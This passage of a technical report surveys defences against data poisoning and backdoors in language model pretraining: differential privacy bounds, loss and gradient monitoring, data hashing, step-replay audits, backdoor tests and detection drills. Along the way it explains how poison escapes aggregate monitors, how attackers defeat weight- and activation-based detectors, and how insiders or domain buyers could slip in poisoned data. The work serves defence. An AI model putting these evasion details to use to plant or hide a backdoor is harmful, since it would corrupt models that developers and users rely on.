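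The paper's own method computes the lengths together with the ordinary gradient, which avoids repeating calculations but moves more data through memory. The option with the least overhead is to measure only the normalization layers, which rescale the model's internal state and have very few weights. The researchers' special code did this with practically no slowdown. In a model with 111 million parameters, the noise scale of the whole model was about 1.4 times that of these layers, and the two rose and fell together.

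This doesn't show that the normalization layers would reveal a single unusual document, because a poisoned document could have a large gradient in the output layer and an ordinary one in the normalization layers.

*OpenGNS* avoids special code by using the gradient from each processor's share of the batch, as McCandlish and colleagues did. With eight processors, each share was an eighth of the batch, which is too much text to isolate the gradient of a single document.

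Filters that need the gradient's direction or singular values can save work by using only the last few layers and scoring documents in a separate pass. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model and can discard each gradient after scoring it. At 50 milliseconds, a billion examples would take about 14 hours on 1,000 processors. Reddy and colleagues processed all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight processors by using a 600-million-parameter model and computing gradients only for its last four blocks of layers. At that speed, a billion examples would take about nine hours on 1,000 processors. Long web documents would take longer, but a company that can afford a large training run could afford this too, so false alarms are a bigger obstacle than computation.

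### Limiting each sequence's influence

Differential privacy limits how much any one training sequence can affect the finished model. It is meant to stop models from revealing private text, but the same limit applies to poisoned sequences. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google pretrained with DP-SGD from the start, on the same data mixture as the earlier Gemma 2 models.

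Clipping limits the effect of each sequence, and the noise hides what remains. The noise would otherwise overwhelm the gradient, so the developers used large batches of about 518,000 sequences, each with 1,024 tokens. That is about 530 million tokens per batch, 126 times as many as in the earlier worked example.

The guarantee has two parameters, $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 1.1\times10^{-10}$. Applied to a backdoor, it says that for any one poisoned sequence,

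$$P(\text{backdoor with the sequence}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{backdoor without it}) + \delta$$

Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, one sequence can multiply the chance of a backdoor by at most 7.4, apart from the tiny $\delta$. This holds for any text the attacker might write, even if the developer never finds it.

Training with differential privacy produces a weaker model. The table compares VaultGemma with two models trained without differential privacy, Google's Gemma 3 1B and the older GPT-2.

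| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers estimate that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 probably comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe, since VaultGemma was trained with the Gemma 2 recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured factual accuracy in generated text and also found that VaultGemma scored lower than Gemma 3. On AI topics, the average scores were 43.2% for VaultGemma, 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2.

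The guarantee also weakens very quickly when an attacker uses more than one sequence. Each additional sequence can multiply the chance by another factor of 7.4. If $p$ is the chance of a backdoor without any poison, applying the inequality $k$ times gives

$$P(\text{backdoor with } k \text{ sequences}) \le e^{k\varepsilon}p + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

Suppose that $p$ is one in a million.

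| Poisoned sequences | Highest chance of a backdoor that the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 2 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 16% |
| 7 or more | 100% |

Even if a backdoor were impossible without poison ($p = 0$), the bound would allow a 46% chance of one with 12 poisoned sequences and would rule out nothing with 13. A poisoned document of the average length that Souly and colleagues used would span at least two of VaultGemma's sequences, so 250 such documents would affect at least 500 sequences. The training mixture can also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. In the worst case, a single poisoned document of that length could affect at least 14 sequences, which exceeds the limit.

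The bound describes the worst case, and a real attack could still fail. VaultGemma's developers prompted it with the beginnings of about a million training samples and detected no memorised continuations, so the method does suppress rare text. But differential privacy is designed to let a model learn patterns that many examples share, and a backdoor repeated in hundreds of documents is such a pattern. Keeping $\varepsilon$ at 2 for 500 sequences together would mean reducing it to 0.004 for each one, which would require much more noise and weaken the model further.

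## What should those who run a large pretraining job monitor?

Developers should keep watching the aggregate loss and gradient norm, because both reveal faults and crude sabotage. To find planted documents, they also need records that standard logs leave out, such as the loss of each document and the exact contents of every batch. Fingerprints of the data files reveal whether anyone has swapped one. Fluent poisoned text in approved data would probably still go undetected.

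| Measure | State of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate loss and gradient norm | Tested in large runs, where they revealed faults but missed two working backdoors | Almost nothing |
| Highest loss, by device or document | Used in a large run for stability, only proposed for finding poison | A change to the training code |
| Loss by source | Proposed | A source label on every document |
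| Batch order and checkpoints | Tested in a 400-billion-token run | Storage |
| Data fingerprints | Standard in computer security | Strict record-keeping |
| Audits of single steps | Tested at small scale, in fine-tuning | Repeating part of the training |
| Backdoor tests on the finished model | Tested at small scale, on fine-tuned models | A clean model for comparison |
| Detection drills | Proposed | A few hundred harmless documents |

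### Aggregate loss and gradient norm

The gradient norm helped the developers of *OPEN-1B* find two software faults. In one early version of the run, the norm rose slowly from about step 25,000 because low-precision attention code was returning gradients of zero. In another, it rose above 300 within a few thousand steps because of the way the software rounded the weights. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a data-handling fault in which one very long document can dominate several batches in a row, causing periodic dips in the loss and spikes in the gradient norm.

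The final *OPEN-1B* run also shows why a single poisoned document doesn't stand out in these curves. After the warm-up, the median gradient norm was 0.128, but 1% of steps had a norm above 0.383, three times the median. A document that raises the norm by 2% can't be distinguished from that variation.

The average training loss rose by 0.10 nats between 150 billion and 250 billion tokens, while the loss on a fixed held-out set fell by 0.04. The developers attribute the rise to changes in the mixture of text. Anyone watching for poisoning should therefore plot both curves, since a rise in training loss alone may only mean that the text has become harder to predict.

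### The highest loss in each step

Looking at small parts of a batch makes an odd document much easier to see, as the earlier calculations showed. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, introduces a measure of this kind called batch heterogeneity:

$$\text{BatchHet}_t = \max_i L_i^{(t)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} L_i^{(t)}$$

Here $L_i^{(t)}$ is the loss of microbatch $i$ at step $t$, and $M$ is the number of microbatches. A microbatch is the few sequences that one processor handles at a time.

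The developers used BatchHet to study stability, not to look for poison. Their software had let long documents continue from one sequence to the next, which filled some microbatches with a single kind of text. When they mixed documents more thoroughly in the last phase of training, BatchHet fell by a factor of 4.2, although the data mixture changed at the same time. Better mixing should also make poison easier to find, because a poisoned document has to stand out from the ordinary differences between microbatches.

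Microbatches can still be too large for their losses to expose a poisoned document. In the earlier worked example, each processor held two sequences. The highest of 1,024 clean losses would typically be about 1.1 nats above the average, while a gibberish document would raise its microbatch's loss by 4.2 nats. *OPEN-1B* used 288 microbatches of 16,384 tokens for most of its run. The same document would fill a tenth of one of these microbatches and raise its loss by about 1 nat, while the highest clean loss would be about 0.7 nats above the average. At the lower estimate of 5 nats per token for gibberish, the rise would be only 0.3 nats, which is too small for the monitor to detect.

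Logging the loss of every document would be better. The software described in *Beam Model Technical Report* already labels each token with its document, so that tokens attend only to their own document. Code like this could add up the loss by label. If documents were as long as those in *OPEN-1B*, a run of 10 trillion tokens would contain about 7 billion documents. Storing an identifier and a loss for each would take around 90 gigabytes, which is very little for such a run.

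This record would catch gibberish, along with many harmless lists and tables, but would miss most fluent poison.

### Loss by source

Developers who record document losses can also average them by source, such as a supplier, a website or a data file. This removes the effect of the mixture changes that moved the *OPEN-1B* curve, and reduces dilution when all the poison comes from one source. The earlier formula for the whole-run signal, $kD/(s\sqrt{n})$, applies to a single source if $n$ counts only that source's sequences. Suppose all 250 gibberish documents in the worked example came from a website that supplied 10,000 sequences. The site's average loss would rise by 0.21 nats, or 42 standard deviations. If the same documents came from a source that supplied 1% of the whole run, the rise would be less than 0.002 nats.

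So each source should be small, and the developer needs to know what loss to expect from it. Earlier snapshots of the same site would be a natural comparison. The method is suited to detecting a bad supplier or a swapped file. It would do little against the comment-section attack that Graf and colleagues studied, which could leave only one poisoned page on each of many sites. The case for the method rests on this calculation rather than on an experiment with poisoned pretraining data.

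### Batch order and checkpoints

If someone discovers a backdoor months after training ends, investigators need to know which documents the model trained on and when in order to trace it. The easiest way to keep that record is to make the data order reproducible. In *OPEN-1B*, a random seed and a list of the data files determine the contents of every batch, regardless of the number of processors. Anyone with both can reconstruct the batch for any of the 80,957 steps.

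Investigators can then find out when the backdoor appeared by trying the trigger on each saved checkpoint. *OPEN-1B* has a checkpoint for every 100 steps. The checkpoints are about 16 gigabytes each, including the optimizer's state, and take up roughly 13 terabytes in total. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 8 petabytes for the same number of checkpoints, so its developer would probably keep fewer.

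A negative result on a pretraining checkpoint isn't conclusive. One of the backdoors of Hu and colleagues hardly responded until after post-training.

Checkpoints may also save part of the run. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through the training data, the model would have trained on about 100 of them by the 40% checkpoint, too few to implant the gibberish backdoor. The developer could remove the remaining poison and resume training from that checkpoint.

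In its guide to attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this kind of tracing "poison forensics" and describes it as an additional layer of defence. If investigators know the behaviour but not the trigger, gradient similarity can help them decide which documents to read first.

### Fingerprints of the data

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. A team that records the hash of each approved file can check it again just before training to see whether the file has changed. Hashing takes little compute. Ten trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes at four bytes each, which one processor core working at a gigabyte per second would hash in about 11 hours.

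An insider could replace both the file and the recorded hash. To address this, the US National Security Agency's guidance *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends that whoever changes a dataset sign the new version and that an append-only ledger record each change. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the data.

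Hashes also protect datasets that consist of links, where an attacker can buy expired domains and change the content behind the links. According to the guidance, gaining enough control to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000 and can cost as little as $60. If the curator published a hash of the original content, the downloader can discard anything that no longer matches.

Checking a hash does not detect poison that was already in the data when the curator computed the hash. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before a snapshot is taken. According to the NSA guidance, such edits could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. Ordinary web crawls have no trusted original to compare with. The guidance suggests trusting content only if it appears on many different sites, but that would exclude most of the web's original writing.

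### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Matching hashes show that the approved files are intact, but they don't show that the training code used them. An insider could train on other text and log the approved batch. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *Pots*, propose a check for this called Proof-of-Training-Steps. It has four steps:

1. The trainer and an auditor start from the same weights.
2. The trainer performs one training step and gives the auditor the new weights, the batch and all the settings.
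3. The auditor repeats the step on the declared batch but updates only the output layer, or the last few layers, and leaves the rest frozen.
4. The auditor measures the distance between the two versions of those layers and rejects the step if it exceeds a threshold. Repeated honest runs show how large the distance can be by chance.

With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of $\eta$, the distance is

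$$\lVert W_{\text{auditor}} - W_{\text{trainer}}\rVert = \eta\,\lVert g(d) - g(\tilde d)\rVert$$

where $d$ is the declared batch, $\tilde d$ is the batch the trainer really used, and $g$ is the gradient for the layers the auditor compares. If the batches are the same, the distance is zero apart from rounding errors. The auditor knows exactly which batch to expect, so the ordinary variation between batches, which hides poison in a loss curve, drops out.

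Freezing the early layers is harmless when checking a single step, because the software computes all the gradients before it changes any weights. Over several steps, the trainer's early layers change while the frozen ones don't, so the results diverge even when the run is honest. Seddik and colleagues saw detection get worse when they checked more than one step at a time.

The method was tested on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to refuse ordinary requests, or obey harmful ones, when a trigger was present. When the auditor retrained only the output layer, the distance with 10% of a batch poisoned clearly exceeded the honest one for every model except Llama 3.2 1B, which needed 50%. At 10%, the refusal backdoor also worked best on that model, with an attack success rate of 56%. Retraining a few more layers made detection considerably better. Checking a step was sometimes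 three times as fast as training it.

The trainer might also run extra poisoned steps without reporting them. Three unreported steps more than tripled the distance, which made them easier to detect than poison in the reported step.

The method defends against an insider who lies about the data, but not against poison in the declared data, such as an outsider's web page that got through the filters. When the poison is declared, $d$ and $\tilde d$ are the same batch, so the auditor's weights move towards the backdoor exactly as the trainer's do, and the distance is zero.

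Seddik and colleagues haven't tested their method in pretraining, where poison could make up a much smaller share of each batch. One swapped sequence in a batch of 2,048 is 0.05% of the batch, about 1/200 of the smallest share they tested. Their method also requires the auditor to use the same hardware as the trainer. They report how large the distances were, but not how often a given threshold would raise a false alarm.

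### Auditing a sample of steps

Exact replay removes the need for a threshold. *OPEN-1B* fixes the order of every calculation, so an auditor's processor should reproduce the published weights to the last bit. Any difference would show that something had changed, even if it was only a single token. Training this way is about five times slower than usual.

Replay takes much less computation if the auditor has matching hardware. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, exact repeatability and record-keeping made training 13% to 50% slower, depending on sequence length. The paper didn't test a pretraining run spread over thousands of processors.

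The auditor doesn't need to check every step. Suppose an insider swaps one document in each of 250 steps. An auditor who replays a random 1% of all steps would catch at least one of them with probability $1-0.99^{250}$, or about 92%. If the insider packs the 250 documents into four steps, the probability falls to about 4%, but each of those batches would hold about 62 poisoned documents, enough gibberish to raise the batch loss by more than 20 standard deviations in the worked example. The insider must not know in advance which steps the auditor will choose, so Xia and colleagues have the trainer seal the records and checkpoints before the auditor picks steps at random.

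They also tested whether loss and update size can help an auditor choose which steps to check. They altered 15 steps across three fine-tuning runs, then ranked all the steps by changes in loss and by how far the weights moved. When the altered steps used a learning rate four times too high, 9 of the 15 ranked in the top 15%, compared with about two expected by chance. When the altered steps skipped the update, only one did. For skipped updates, an auditor who concentrated on the top of the ranking would have needed more checks than with random sampling in two of the three runs. Single poisoned documents barely affect either measure, so random selection is probably safer for finding them.

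Logs can also be false. In one test, the trainer reported that the weights hadn't changed during a step, and replay showed that they had. But replay has the same limit as Proof-of-Training-Steps, and Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude harmful data that the trainer has declared.

### Testing the finished model

Many tests for backdoors compare a suspect model with a clean one. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, fine-tuned various backdoors into a 4-billion-parameter model and compared the results with the original. Their best method translates the difference in weights into a ranked list of words. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten words included one that named the backdoor.

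The researchers knew which word to look for, but a real investigator would have to recognise it in the list. An attacker can also evade every method tested. Training the backdoor to leave no trace on ordinary text defeated the methods that compare outputs or internal activity, and rearranging the model's internal units defeated those that compare weights.

The larger problem for pretraining is the need for a clean original model. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the base model already has the backdoor, and comparing it with a fine-tuned version may show no trace of it. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) propose a test in *BackFlush* that has the same problem. They argue that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily, so they check whether its loss on examples with made-up triggers is lower than a clean baseline model's.

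According to the survey by Petrowitsch and colleagues, other tests that search for the trigger usually require knowing or guessing the behaviour it causes, and classifiers that detect backdoors from a model's weights must be trained on a large collection of clean and backdoored models. A developer can still list a few unacceptable behaviours, such as running an unknown command, and search for inputs that cause them. It makes sense to run this search before and after post-training, given what Hu and colleagues found.

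### A detection drill

The detection power of these measures on a particular company's data isn't known in advance, but a drill could measure it. Someone outside the monitoring team would insert harmless marked documents into the training data, keep a sealed list of them, and later count how many the monitor had flagged.

The team can run a first version of this test without any training, by computing the losses of the marked documents with a saved checkpoint and comparing them with the losses of ordinary documents. If reviewers have time to read 10,000 documents, the detection power is the share of marked documents that rank among the 10,000 most suspicious. Inserting the marked documents into a real run also tests the logging, the alarms and the people who respond to them.

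The drill should include several kinds of document, such as gibberish, text that changes language, and fluent prose, with a separate result for each. If a monitor flags none of 100 documents of one kind, its true detection rate for that kind is very probably below 3%. If it flags 60, the true rate is probably between 50% and 69%.

Each document should contain a different made-up trigger so that the model doesn't learn a real backdoor. This makes the drill slightly too easy, because the marked documents stay unfamiliar to the model, while those in a real attack may become familiar.

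Two published experiments come close to such a drill. Bordt and Pawelczyk had a backdoored pretraining run and a matching clean one, but they didn't measure how often an alarm would catch the poisoned documents. Xia and colleagues counted how many deliberately altered steps their ranking identified, but they altered the training procedure and used fine-tuning runs.

A tester can verify the fingerprint check the same way, by replacing one approved file with a harmless copy that differs by a few words. The run should then not start.

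### What official guidance asks for

Like OWASP, NIST considers general sabotage fairly easy to detect. For backdoors, it says filtering training data works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. For models trained on web data, it recommends checking the hashes of downloads and warns that finding poison in a large collection "may be very difficult".

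The NSA guidance also concentrates on the data. It recommends using signatures and hashes, running anomaly detection before training, and removing suspicious examples. It describes filtering at web scale as a "best-effort endeavor". Unlike OWASP, it doesn't recommend that developers monitor the loss or gradient norm. Its main audience is organisations that use AI in their operations, such as defence contractors and federal agencies.

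Some of the guidance fits backdoors poorly. It recommends adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but extra clean data gave no protection in later experiments by Souly and colleagues. It also says that abrupt, dramatic changes in a system's performance are more likely than gradual ones to indicate an attack, which may be true of sabotage but not of a well-made backdoor.

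*OPEN-1B* shows that a laboratory can document its data thoroughly without checking it for poison. Its developers relied on the filters that the makers of four public datasets had already applied. They added only three of their own, which kept the more educational web pages, restricted the code by licence and file size, and removed empty documents.
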